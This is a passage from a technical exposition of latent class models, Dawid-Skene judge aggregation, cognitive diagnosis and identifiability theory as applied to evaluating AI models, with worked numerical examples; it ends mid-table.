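The product follows from assuming that results are conditionally independent given the class, and the sum weights each class by its share. For continuous scores, analysts replace the pass probabilities with normal distributions and call the method latent profile analysis.

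The earlier illustration of conditional independence, in which strong AI models pass each item with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.3, is a latent class model with two classes of equal size. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an AI model belongs to each class, given its results. An AI model that passes all three items is strong with probability 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.027), or 0.96. One that passes only two is strong with probability 0.56, so its class is almost undecided after three items.

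### One round of expectation-maximisation

In practice the analyst knows neither the shares nor the pass probabilities. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which is also used to fit item response models, estimates both. Suppose 1,000 AI models take three items, and their results match exactly the proportions that the strong and weak classes would produce. The analyst starts by wrongly guessing that the two classes, A and B, are equal in size and have pass probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on every item.

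The first step calculates the probability that each AI model belongs to class A under that guess. Two passes and a failure have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 in class A and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 in the other class, so a model with those results belongs to class A with probability 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

| Items passed | AI models | Probability of class A | Expected number in class A |
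|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 378 | 0.985 | 372.2 |
| 2 | 216 | 0.800 | 172.8 |
| 1 | 234 | 0.200 | 46.8 |
| 0 | 172 | 0.015 | 2.6 |

The second step treats these fractions as head counts. Class A now has 594.4 expected members, so its share rises from 0.5 to 0.59. If the passes are spread evenly over the items, 600 AI models passed item 1, and 503.0 of those passes belong to class A. Class A's new pass probability for the item is therefore 503.0 / 594.4 = 0.85. Class B has the other 97.0 passes and 405.6 expected members, so its new pass probability is 97.0 / 405.6 = 0.24.

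A second round gives a share of 0.585 and pass probabilities of 0.853 and 0.243. The estimates are moving slowly towards the true values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. Dawid and Skene (1979) called the algorithm "slow but sure" in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so analysts run it from several random starting points. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), which grouped survey respondents in Latin America, used 20 starting points for each number of classes.

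### Classing AI models and classing items

In the example, the classes were groups of AI models. The same mathematics applies when the classes are groups of items, such as true and false claims or safe and unsafe responses. The AI models then act as judges, and their verdicts are the evidence for each item's class.

When latent classes group AI models, conditional independence applies to one model's results on different items, and when they group answers, it applies to different judges' verdicts on the same answer. The sample consists of whatever is being classified, so five judges who rate 2,000 answers provide 2,000 cases for classifying answers but only five for classifying judges, which is far too few.

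### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where several clinicians might record different answers to the same question and nobody knows the true one. Let $\pi_z$ be the share of items in true state $z$, and let $m_e(a \mid z)$ be the probability, from judge $e$'s confusion matrix, of verdict $a$ in that state. A safety judge might have this matrix:

| True state | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" |
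|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This judge misses a fifth of unsafe responses but seldom raises a false alarm. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference.

EM alternates as before. Given the current estimates, the probability that an item is in state $z$ is

$$P(z \mid a_1, \dots, a_E) \propto \pi_z \prod_{e=1}^{E} m_e(a_e \mid z).$$

The algorithm then re-estimates each entry of a judge's confusion matrix as the expected number of items in state $z$ to which the judge gave verdict $a$, divided by the expected number of items in state $z$. The judges can be different AI models or, as in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), one model under different prompts.

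A confusion matrix has two free parameters per judge for a two-way verdict but 20 for a five-point scale, so a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each parameter. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the matrix with an item response model for ordered ratings, which needs only five parameters per judge for a five-point scale (one discrimination and four thresholds). Ahn proves that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct. The item response model requires ordered ratings, so it can't be used for unordered categories such as types of error.

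Dawid-Skene also gives each judge one confusion matrix for all items, regardless of who wrote the answers. But AI judges may favour their own answers, so *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers a weaker assumption that allows a judge's error rates to differ when it grades itself.

Conditional independence is most doubtful when one AI model judges the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven AI models. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, verdicts on the same item correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the AI model and the prompt. Ten such verdicts therefore carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. To correct for this, the study gives each item its own probability of acceptance, which varies around the average for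 items in the same true state. For panels of different judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) generalises the EM algorithm to allow correlated errors, with Dawid-Skene as the special case in which errors are uncorrelated.

### Three judges worked by hand

Agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy without an answer key. Suppose three judges mark answers as right or wrong, and each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%.

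Two judges agree when both are correct or both are mistaken. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement rate is

$$A_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

Writing $d_e = 2p_e - 1$, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one, simplifies this to $2A_{12} - 1 = d_1d_2$. The three agreement rates give

$$d_1d_2 = 0.48, \qquad d_1d_3 = 0.32, \qquad d_2d_3 = 0.24.$$

These equations have the same form as those for the three benchmarks in the factor example, and the same trick solves them:

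$$d_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

If $d_1$ is 0.8, then $d_2$ is 0.6 and $d_3$ is 0.4, so the judges' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. When right and wrong answers are equally common, each $d_e$ is a loading, because it equals the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth.

The other square root, −0.8, gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and fits equally well, because subtracting every judge's accuracy from 1 leaves the rates of agreement between judges unchanged. The rates at which individual judges mark answers as right don't distinguish the two solutions either. If judge 1 marks 58% of answers as right, the first solution implies that 60% actually are right, and the second implies 40%.

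Choosing between the versions requires an assumption that the verdicts don't supply. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* picks the version that agrees better with the majority vote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* assumes only that a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which is a weaker condition than judging both right and wrong answers correctly more than half the time. One small AI model in the study accepted 79% of wrong answers but still met the weaker condition because it accepted right answers slightly more often.

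The accuracies also determine how to weigh disagreements. If judge 1 marks an answer as right and the other two mark it as wrong, the probability of these marks is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 when the answer is right and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 when it is wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the answer is right with probability 0.49, so judge 1's mark carries almost as much weight as the other two combined.

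With three judges, the model fits perfectly for the same reason as it did with three benchmarks, and a fourth judge would again make the model testable. Two judges are too few because their single agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two AI classifiers and used 400 human labels to start the algorithm, along with priors that favoured accurate classifiers. How well such estimates match a real answer key has to be tested separately.

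### Cognitive diagnosis models

Educational testers use a more structured latent class model, called a cognitive diagnosis model, to find out which skills a student has. Each class is a profile that marks every skill as mastered or not mastered. A table called the Q-matrix lists the skills each item requires, with one row per item, so it amounts to a full set of construct labels.

The DINA model, a common version, requires every listed skill:

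$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if AI model } i \text{ has mastered every skill that item } j \text{ needs,} \\ g_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an item needs both algebra and geometry, with $c_j = 0.9$ and $g_j = 0.2$. An AI model that has mastered both skills passes with probability 0.9. One with only algebra passes with probability 0.2, the same as one with neither. The additive item response model would let strong algebra make up for weak geometry, and DINA rules this out. (A sister model, DINO, requires any one of the listed skills instead.)

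With $K$ skills there are $2^K$ classes, so at $K = 20$ standard EM would have to calculate 1,048,576 class probabilities for every AI model. The other obstacle is building the Q-matrix by hand, which *Curriculum Brain* (2026) calls the real barrier to using latent class models at scale. Experts can do this in a narrow field, and *From Scores to Skills* (2025) used an expert-made Q-matrix to diagnose language models on finance, but general benchmarks have thousands of questions.

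### Learning the Q-matrix with text embeddings

*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) addresses both obstacles. It drafts a Q-matrix from the text of the questions, then revises it using the AI models' answers.

The draft starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Liu and colleagues embedded each question in MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, together with its worked solution. They then compressed the embeddings to 20 dimensions and clustered them, discouraging clusters that mixed the benchmark's seven official question types. This produced 28 clusters of at least ten questions each. A language model described the skill behind each cluster, and the researchers compared its descriptions with characteristic keywords. The draft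 assigns exactly one skill to each question.

The fitting algorithm updates one skill for one AI model at a time, so it doesn't have to list the $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) possible profiles. It calculates how much better the answers fit if the AI model has mastered the skill than if it hasn't, then draws "mastered" or "not mastered" with the corresponding odds. It updates each entry of the Q-matrix the same way, except that the odds also include a prior with a 0.9 probability that the draft is right. Finally, it updates $c_j$ and $g_j$ for each question and starts again. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of AI models, questions and skills. With 3,000 simulated AI models, 2,000 questions and 30 skills, fitting took under seven minutes on average.

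To test whether the method could recover a known Q-matrix, Liu and colleagues simulated data from the DINA model in 64 settings. They gave the algorithm a draft Q-matrix in which a tenth of the entries had been set to 0 or 1 at random, so about 5% were wrong. With 3,000 AI models, the algorithm corrected nearly all of these errors. In the hardest setting, with 500 AI models, 1,000 items and 30 skills, 95.5% of the entries were right, only slightly more than the draft's 95% or so.

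Mastery profiles were harder to recover. With 30 skills, 1,000 noisy items and 3,000 AI models, the algorithm got 98% of individual skills right but only 61% of complete profiles. Doubling the number of items raised the share of correct complete profiles to 94%, whereas adding AI models beyond 1,000 made little difference. This is expected, because the evidence about an AI model's skills comes from its own answers.

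Liu and colleagues took their real data from a public leaderboard and dropped AI models and questions with under 5% correct answers, which left 2,765 models and 903 questions. The algorithm kept many of the draft Q-matrix's assignments and changed others sensibly. For a question about the shortest distance from a point to a parabola, the draft listed only "Range of Functions", and the algorithm added "Solve Equations", which the solution requires.

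Other additions are less convincing. A question about the sum of the odd integers between 500 and 700 was assigned the skill "Game Theory with Integers", which the paper's appendix calls noise. But the appendix explains the same addition to a question about the domain of a square root as a form of strategic reasoning. The prior may be too weak to keep such additions out. It penalizes an added skill by only 2.2 units of log-likelihood, or 0.0008 for each of the 2,765 AI models, so a tiny departure from the DINA model could be enough to add one.

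The fit is also hard to reconcile with the idea of mastery, because an AI model with every skill that a question needed still failed about half the time on average. Average mastery across the 28 skills ranked the AI models in almost the same order as accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Some differences between skills may still be informative. For example, the DeepSeek family averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations. However, the number of skills came from clustering the texts, and the study reports no comparison with a model that uses a single continuous ability.

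*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a model of many skills with a model of one ability, using data from language models. It had a language model list the skills needed for 9,523 items, then grouped those skills into 100. Human annotators accepted 84% of a sample of 780 pairings between skills and items. Unlike DINA, the method lets mastery take any value between 0 and 1. Its skill estimates were very stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between training runs. But a two-parameter logistic model with one ability was better at predicting new pairings of known AI models with known items, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.82. This result doesn't show that the 100 skills are unreal, because the simpler model learned each item's difficulty directly, while SkillEval had to infer it from the item's text.

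### Choosing the number of classes

Analysts usually fit models with one, two, three or more classes and compare them. They can use BIC, as with factor models, or the bootstrap likelihood ratio test, which checks whether $C$ classes fit significantly better than $C - 1$. For this test, they simulate many datasets from the smaller model, fit both models to each, and check whether fit improves more in the real data than in the simulated data. *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries* (2026) reports that in simulation studies, BIC and this test identified the correct number of classes most reliably among the criteria of their kind. It also gives a recommended minimum of 5% to 8% of the sample for the smallest class.

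Those simulations had a correct number of classes, but with real data, model fit can keep improving as classes are added. *How do people plan digitally* (2026) fitted two to seven profiles to users of a planning app. BIC fell at every step, from 9,793 to 8,061, and the bootstrap test supported every addition. The study kept three profiles, partly because they were easier to interpret. Three profiles are a defensible summary of the data, but weak evidence that exactly three kinds of user exist.

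### When classes are slices of a continuum

Such a pattern can occur because the hidden property is continuous. A latent class model can approximate a smooth range of ability by dividing it into classes, and more data will usually justify narrower classes.

Correlations alone cannot distinguish a continuous factor from discrete classes. The three benchmarks in the factor example had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Two equally large classes of AI model, with no continuous factor, would produce the same correlations if their average scores differed by 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 standard deviations on the three benchmarks. With two equal classes, the correlation between two benchmarks is one quarter of the product of the class differences, so benchmarks 1 and 2 correlate at 1.8 × 1.6 / 4 = 0.72. The other correlations are 0.63 and 0.56.

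The shape of the score distribution provides more information. With normal errors, the two classes would produce two clear humps on benchmark 1, while a normally distributed factor would produce one. But the humps merge once the class averages are less than two within-class standard deviations apart, as they are on benchmark 3. Selection can also create humps when the ability is continuous, for instance if a leaderboard contains many small AI models and many large ones but few in between.

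Comparing the classes item by item also helps. If one class does better than another on every item, the two may be high and low ranges of one continuous ability. If each class does better on some items, such as one on algebra and the other on history, they cannot be ranges of a single ability that helps on every item, but they could still be regions of a space with two continuous abilities.

Hybrid models test the question more directly by allowing both classes and a continuous ability $\theta$:

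$$\ln\frac{P(Y_j = 1 \mid \theta, c)}{P(Y_j = 0 \mid \theta, c)} = a_j(\theta - b_j) + \delta_{jc}.$$

*A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) describes a version for graded responses in which each class has its own mean and variance of $\theta$. If every $\delta_{jc}$ is zero, the classes differ only in their distributions of ability. A nonzero value means that members of different classes with equal ability have different response probabilities on item $j$. In AI evaluation, this could happen if some AI models had seen some of the questions in training. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) cautions that the fitted model cannot establish what caused such a difference.

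A few classes may be enough once a continuous ability variable accounts for differences in overall level. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) fitted a model with both continuous ability and latent classes to a fourth-grade mathematics test. The two-class model had the best BIC, and a third class was too small to matter.

### Latent classes among AI models

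Few published studies apply latent class or latent profile analysis to a population of AI models. The most direct example, *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Wan, 2025), studies attitudes. It gave 28 AI models a questionnaire of 640 statements about hierarchy, equality, individualism and fate. For nine of these models, it reduced each model's answers to four scores, ran a latent profile analysis and reported six "personas", such as the "Disillusioned Egalitarian".

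Nine AI models are too few to support six classes. Three of the classes contain one AI model each, and the other three contain two. The statistical model, as specified by Li and colleagues, has 89 adjustable parameters, but the data consist of only 36 numbers. They used BIC to select six classes, which was also the largest number they allowed. BIC offers little protection against choosing too many classes here, because the likelihood can grow without limit as the normal distribution around a single AI model narrows, unless the software prevents it.

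The personas may also be sections of a continuum rather than distinct types. In the published scores, each pair of the four attitudes correlates at between 0.71 and 0.92 in absolute value, so the nine AI models lie close to a single line, with InternLM at one end and Gemini and GPT-4o near the other.

Some studies group AI models by ordinary clustering instead. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) sorted AI models into six clusters by how they graded programming assignments. One cluster held two DeepSeek models that often gave half marks. This clustering can reveal models that grade similarly, but it doesn't estimate response probabilities or test conditional independence, so it provides little evidence that the groups are distinct kinds.

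## What theory proves can be recovered without labels

Several of the worked examples had more than one solution. The three benchmarks could all have had negative loadings, and the three judges could have been mostly wrong instead of mostly right. More data would not show which solution is correct in either case, because the competing solutions predict exactly the same data. Mathematicians have worked out which ambiguities each model has and which assumptions remove them.

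### Identifiability and estimation error

A model is identifiable if the full distribution of the data could come from only one set of parameter values, apart from stated symmetries such as a change of sign. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes the question as what an analyst could recover if they knew that distribution exactly.

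Estimation error is a separate problem that arises because samples are finite. With 60 unrelated AI models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.13, and with 6,000 the error falls to 0.013. But if two sets of loadings imply the same correlations, a larger sample doesn't help to choose between them.

Many of the theorems hold only generically, meaning that they can fail for some parameter values, but values drawn at random have zero probability of being among them. These exceptions still matter in practice because estimates become unstable near them. In some models, for example, a judge who guesses is an exception, so estimates are unstable when a judge's accuracy is close to chance. The theorems also assume that the model is correct, so a proof of identifiability is not evidence for the model.

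### Sign, scale and rotation

In a factor model, an analyst can reverse the sign of all the loadings on a factor, and of every AI model's score on it, without changing any prediction. The predictions also stay the same if the analyst doubles the factor scores and halves the loadings. Fixing each factor's variance at 1 settles the scale. Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* that without this convention, the loadings on a factor show only relative strengths.

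Rotation is a more serious ambiguity. In this invented example, two uncorrelated factors explain six benchmarks, and the last two columns give the loadings after a rotation of 45 degrees:

| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Calculus | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| History | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
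| Law | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Literature | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both versions imply the same correlations. Algebra and Geometry correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 in the original version and at 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.57 × 0.49 = 0.56 in the rotated one. Algebra and History correlate at 0 in both. The same holds for any number of factors and any rotation matrix $Q$, because $QQ'$ is the identity matrix:

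$$(LQ)(LQ)' = LQQ'L' = LL'.$$

An analyst would interpret the original loadings as separate abilities in mathematics and the humanities. After rotation, all six benchmarks load positively on one factor, which meets the usual definition of a general factor, and the other factor contrasts the humanities with mathematics. A general factor can therefore appear even when half the benchmarks are unrelated to the other half.

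Even more solutions fit if the factors are allowed to correlate. With two factors, a rotation that keeps them uncorrelated (orthogonal) has one free angle, while a rotation that lets them correlate (oblique) has two.

### What varimax and oblimin assume

Analysts usually choose the rotation that makes the loadings simplest. Varimax, the best-known orthogonal method, maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026, *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*). This favours columns with a few large loadings and many near zero. In the example, the variance is 0.068 in each original column and 0.003 in each rotated one, so varimax selects the original loadings.

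Direct oblimin is an oblique method that discourages benchmarks from loading on several factors at once. For two factors, its simplest version, quartimin, minimises

$$\sum_j \lambda_{j1}^2\lambda_{j2}^2,$$

which is 0 for the original loadings and 0.39 for the rotated ones. The full method has a setting that controls how far the factors correlate. According to *Temporal Functional Factor Analysis of Brain Connectivity* (2025), the factors correlate most when the setting is zero, which gives quartimin, and less as it becomes more negative.

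Varimax also assumes that the capabilities are uncorrelated. If mathematics and the humanities in the example correlated at 0.5, Algebra and History would correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. But with uncorrelated factors, the original pattern of zeros implies a correlation of 0, so varimax could not return that pattern. Varimax also works against general factors, because a column in which every loading is 0.7 has no variance.

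Choosing the simplest table of loadings recovers the true one under a strong condition, that each benchmark loads on at most one factor. *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (Liu, Wallin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in this case, minimising the sum of the absolute loadings, or of certain powers of them, recovers the table up to the order and signs of its columns.

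That guarantee fails when some benchmarks depend on two factors, as in a bifactor structure, where every benchmark depends on general ability and one narrower skill. Smooth criteria such as quartimin then typically miss the exact pattern of zeros, even without estimation error. Liu, Wallin and colleagues also give an example with seven variables and two factors in which minimizing the sum of absolute loadings gives the wrong loading table, while minimizing the sum of their square roots gives the right one.

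The shape of the score distribution can also help identify the factors. If the factors are independent and normally distributed, so is every orthogonal rotation of them, and the data can't show which rotation is correct. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) proves that varimax can identify the factors when they are leptokurtic, meaning extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Sparse factors, on which most AI models would score zero, meet this condition, and analysts can look for signs of it in their data. The condition is plausible for a rare specialised skill, but less so for a general ability.

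### How many factors a set of benchmarks allows

With $p$ benchmarks, an analyst has $p(p-1)/2$ correlations to explain. An exploratory model with $k$ factors has $pk$ loadings, of which $k(k-1)/2$ are redundant because of rotation. Subtracting gives the degrees of freedom:

$$df = \frac{p(p-1)}{2} - pk + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} = \frac{(p-k)^2 - (p+k)}{2}.$$

For six benchmarks, this is 9 with one factor, 4 with two, 0 with three and −3 with four. Six benchmarks therefore allow at most three exploratory factors. Solving for the largest $k$ gives the Ledermann bound, which *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) states as

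$$k \leq \frac{2p + 1 - \sqrt{8p+1}}{2}.$$

Five benchmarks allow two factors by this count, and eight allow four. The limit depends on the number of columns, so splitting benchmarks into questions raises it. Hardy and colleagues could fit six factors to a six-benchmark leaderboard because they analysed individual questions.

Even at the limit, the solution may not be unique. Sturma and colleagues cite a 1939 result that a model with six variables (here, benchmarks) and three factors generically has two sets of uniquenesses, each with its own loadings, and that the two solutions are not rotations of each other. Adding a seventh benchmark generically removes this ambiguity, but the loadings are still determined only up to rotation.

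The correlations also put no upper limit on the number of factors. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2022) cites a 1950 proof that if some number of factors fits, infinitely many solutions with more factors fit too. An analyst therefore has to look for the smallest number that fits, and can easily overestimate it.

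Fixing some loadings at zero in a confirmatory model leaves fewer to estimate, but identifiability depends on where the zeros are as well as how many there are. Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter prove that the uniquenesses are generically identifiable if the pattern of zeros satisfies the 3-5-7-9 rule. The rule requires each factor to have nonzero loadings on at least three benchmarks, any two factors together to cover at least five, any three at least seven, and so on.

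A pattern can fail the rule and still be identifiable. Sturma and colleagues discuss an example with three factors and six benchmarks. Each factor has nonzero loadings on three benchmarks, and each pair of factors shares exactly one benchmark. These loadings are generically unique up to sign. Their criterion can certify more such patterns because it works through the graph of factors and benchmarks piece by piece.

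### Factors with only two benchmarks

Suppose that two honesty benchmarks correlate at 0.42 with each other and at zero with everything else. An honesty factor behind them must satisfy

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 0.42.$$

The loadings could be 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.84 and 0.5. $\lambda_1$ could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1, so the factor could explain anywhere from 18% to all of the variance in the first benchmark. Setting the loadings equal gives 0.65 for each, but that value comes from the analyst's assumption, since the data contain only one relevant correlation.

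The problem disappears if the factor correlates with another one. Suppose the true loadings are 0.7 and 0.6, honesty correlates at 0.5 with mathematical ability, and Algebra loads at 0.8 on mathematics. The honesty benchmarks then correlate with Algebra at 0.28 and 0.24, and the method from the three-benchmark example works again:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{0.42 \times 0.28}{0.24} = 0.49.$$

Researchers would like an honesty measure to be unrelated to capability, but two honesty benchmarks aren't enough to identify such a factor. A weak correlation barely helps. If honesty correlated at only 0.05 with mathematics, the two honesty benchmarks would correlate with Algebra at 0.028 and 0.024, and the sampling error in a table of 60 AI models would be much larger than either correlation. The straightforward solution is to add a third honesty benchmark.

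A factor that loads on only one benchmark can't be distinguished from that benchmark's unique variance. Methods that automatically set small loadings to zero can therefore create an identification problem by leaving a factor with too few benchmarks. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) warns that the literature on these methods hardly ever addresses this problem.

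### Why factor scores remain indeterminate

Even if we knew the loadings exactly, we could not determine each AI model's factor score. With three benchmarks and one factor, an AI model's results give three equations, $x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j$, in four unknowns, the factor score $f$ and the three errors $e_j$. Any value of $f$ satisfies the equations if each error is $e_j = x_j - \lambda_j f$.

The regression method gives the best linear prediction of $f$, but many different sets of scores agree equally well with the model. Let $R^2$ be the share of the factor's variance that the benchmarks predict. An analyst can take the predicted scores and add any variable that is uncorrelated with every benchmark and has variance $1 - R^2$. The result has the right variance and the right correlation with each benchmark. Subtracting the same variable works just as well. The two sets of scores then correlate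 with each other at

$$R^2 - (1 - R^2) = 2R^2 - 1.$$

For the earlier benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, $R^2$ is 0.875, so two equally valid sets of factor scores may correlate at only 0.75. If all three loadings were 0.5, $R^2$ would be 0.5 and the two sets might not correlate at all. With ten benchmarks that each had a loading of 0.5, the minimum correlation would be 0.54. Adding AI models does not reduce this indeterminacy, because each new model has its own unknown score. An analyst who wants to rank AI models on a weak factor therefore needs more benchmarks.

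### Three views of a latent class

Latent class models do not have this rotation problem. Under the right conditions, the data determine both the size of each class and how its members respond. The central result, from the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, applies to three "views", which are measurements that are conditionally independent given the class. A view could be one judge's verdict, one test item or a group of items.

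For each view, write a table with one row per class, listing the probability of each response. The table's Kruskal rank $I$ is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If there are $C$ classes, none of them empty, and

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2C + 2,$$

then the distribution of the data determines every parameter, up to the names of the classes.

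For two classes and three judges who give yes-or-no verdicts, each Kruskal rank is 2 as long as the judge responds differently to the two classes. The ranks then sum to 6, the minimum required. If one judge guesses, that judge's two rows are identical, so the rank falls to 1 and the condition fails. Kruskal's theorem allows each judge a separate error rate for each class, whereas the earlier calculation with three judges assumed that each was equally accurate on right and wrong answers. The separate error rates bring the number of unknowns to seven, which matches the seven independent frequencies from the eight possible combinations of verdicts.

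Two views are not enough. Two judges supply only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so a whole range of solutions fits.

Allman and colleagues extended the theorem to more items by combining them into three groups. For example, five pass/fail items can be split into two pairs, each with four possible results, and a single item with two. For four classes, the ranks are generically 4, 4 and 2, which add up to the required 10. In general, $C$ classes are generically identifiable from $2\lceil\log_2 C\rceil + 1$ pass/fail items, where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives three items for two classes, five for three or four classes, and seven for eight.

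A model can have fewer parameters than there are independent frequencies in the data and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four pass/fail items, which has 14 parameters and 15 independent frequencies. The parameters can produce only a 13-dimensional set of distributions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

For continuous scores, three benchmarks are enough to recover any number of classes, provided that on each benchmark no class's score distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. The distributions can have any shape, so the result doesn't depend on the normality assumption in latent profile analysis.

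The theorems assume that the number of classes is known, which it rarely is. They also don't determine which name belongs to which class, as the two solutions for the three judges showed. With three classes, there are six ways to assign the names. If two classes respond identically to everything, only their combined size is identifiable. Restricted models need their own proofs. In the DINA model, for instance, many skill profiles have the same chance of passing an item by design, so DINA could be an exception to a generic theorem.

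### When errors may depend on one another

The three-view theorem requires conditional independence, a doubtful assumption for AI judges that learned from similar data. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) allow the judges' errors to depend on one another in any way. They ask what can still be learned about the share of items that are truly positive, such as responses that are toxic.

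Without further assumptions, nothing can be recovered from unlabelled scores. In one dataset, three AI models classified 1,000 responses as toxic or not. None of the models flagged 34.8% of the responses, exactly one flagged 17.2%, two flagged 29.5% and all three flagged 18.5%. Suppose that toxic and harmless responses each produce these same frequencies. Any mixture of the two would then produce them as well, so the toxic share could be anything from 0 to 1.

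The judges tend to agree. If their verdicts are conditionally independent given the class, this agreement implies that the response distribution differs between the two classes, because otherwise the verdicts would be unrelated overall. This inference fails if errors may be dependent, since shared mistakes can then account for all of the agreement.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that if a method always reports an interval, and that interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time in every case, the method must report the whole range from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples, however large the samples are.

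To narrow the possible range for the share of toxic responses, an analyst has to know something about how far apart the toxic and harmless classes are. Assuming that toxic responses attract more flags is not enough in its usual formal versions, which require only that they attract at least as many, either on average or at every threshold. Two classes with identical flag distributions meet that requirement, so the share can still be anything from 0 to 1.

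That information can come from a validation sample with known answers. Let $\bar w$ be the average score, $a$ a lower limit on sensitivity (the average score of truly positive items) and $b$ a lower limit on specificity (one minus the average score of truly negative items). The true share $\theta$ then satisfies

$$\frac{\bar w + b - 1}{b} \leq \theta \leq \frac{\bar w}{a},$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1 if necessary.

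Suppose a judge flags 40% of items, so that $\bar w$ is 0.40, and its sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.9. The judge flags at least 90% of the truly positive items, so 0.9 times their share cannot exceed 0.40, and the share is at most 0.44. The lower limit follows from the largest number of flags that a given share could produce. At most, the judge flags every positive item and 10% of the negative ones, so

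$$0.40 \leq \theta + 0.1(1 - \theta),$$

which makes the share at least 0.33. If both rates were known to be exactly 0.9, the share would be exactly 0.375, so the width of the range reflects uncertainty about the judge rather than about the sample.

These limits use only the average score. If a score has several levels, such as the fraction of five prompts on which a model says yes, its full distribution can narrow the range. In a simulation with a true share of 0.65, and with sensitivity and specificity assumed to be at least 0.7, using the full distribution narrowed the range from 0.38–0.81 to 0.48–0.78.

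The toxicity data also show why it helps to keep each judge's verdicts. Experts had found 65% of the 1,000 responses toxic. With each judge's verdicts and measured error rates, the range for this share was 50% to 71%, but with only the number of flags per response it was 35% to 73%. A count doesn't show which judges flagged a response, which matters here because GPT-4 caught 80% of toxic responses and Claude-2 only 35%. GPT-4's verdicts alone gave the same range as all three judges' verdicts together.

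The researchers estimated the error rates from the same 1,000 responses, so this range is somewhat optimistic. When they replaced the rates with cautious lower limits, the range widened to between 0.47 and 0.74.

### Ranking AI models instead of measuring them

Finding out only which of two AI models gives better answers can require much less information. Vossler and colleagues prove that a single judge who marks answers right or wrong is enough, if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every AI model it grades. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a share $\pi$ of an AI model's answers are right, the judge accepts a share $0.2 + 0.5\pi$ of them all, which rises with $\pi$. Ranking the models by acceptance rate therefore gives the correct order, even if nobody knows the 0.2 or the 0.5. If judges may grade their own answers differently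 from other models' answers, two judges and four AI models are enough.

With three or more score levels, the ranking is no longer identifiable in general. Suppose a judge grades two AI models' answers as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3):

| AI model | Graded poor | Graded fair | Graded good | Mean if the judge is perfect | Mean if the judge marks half of good answers as fair |
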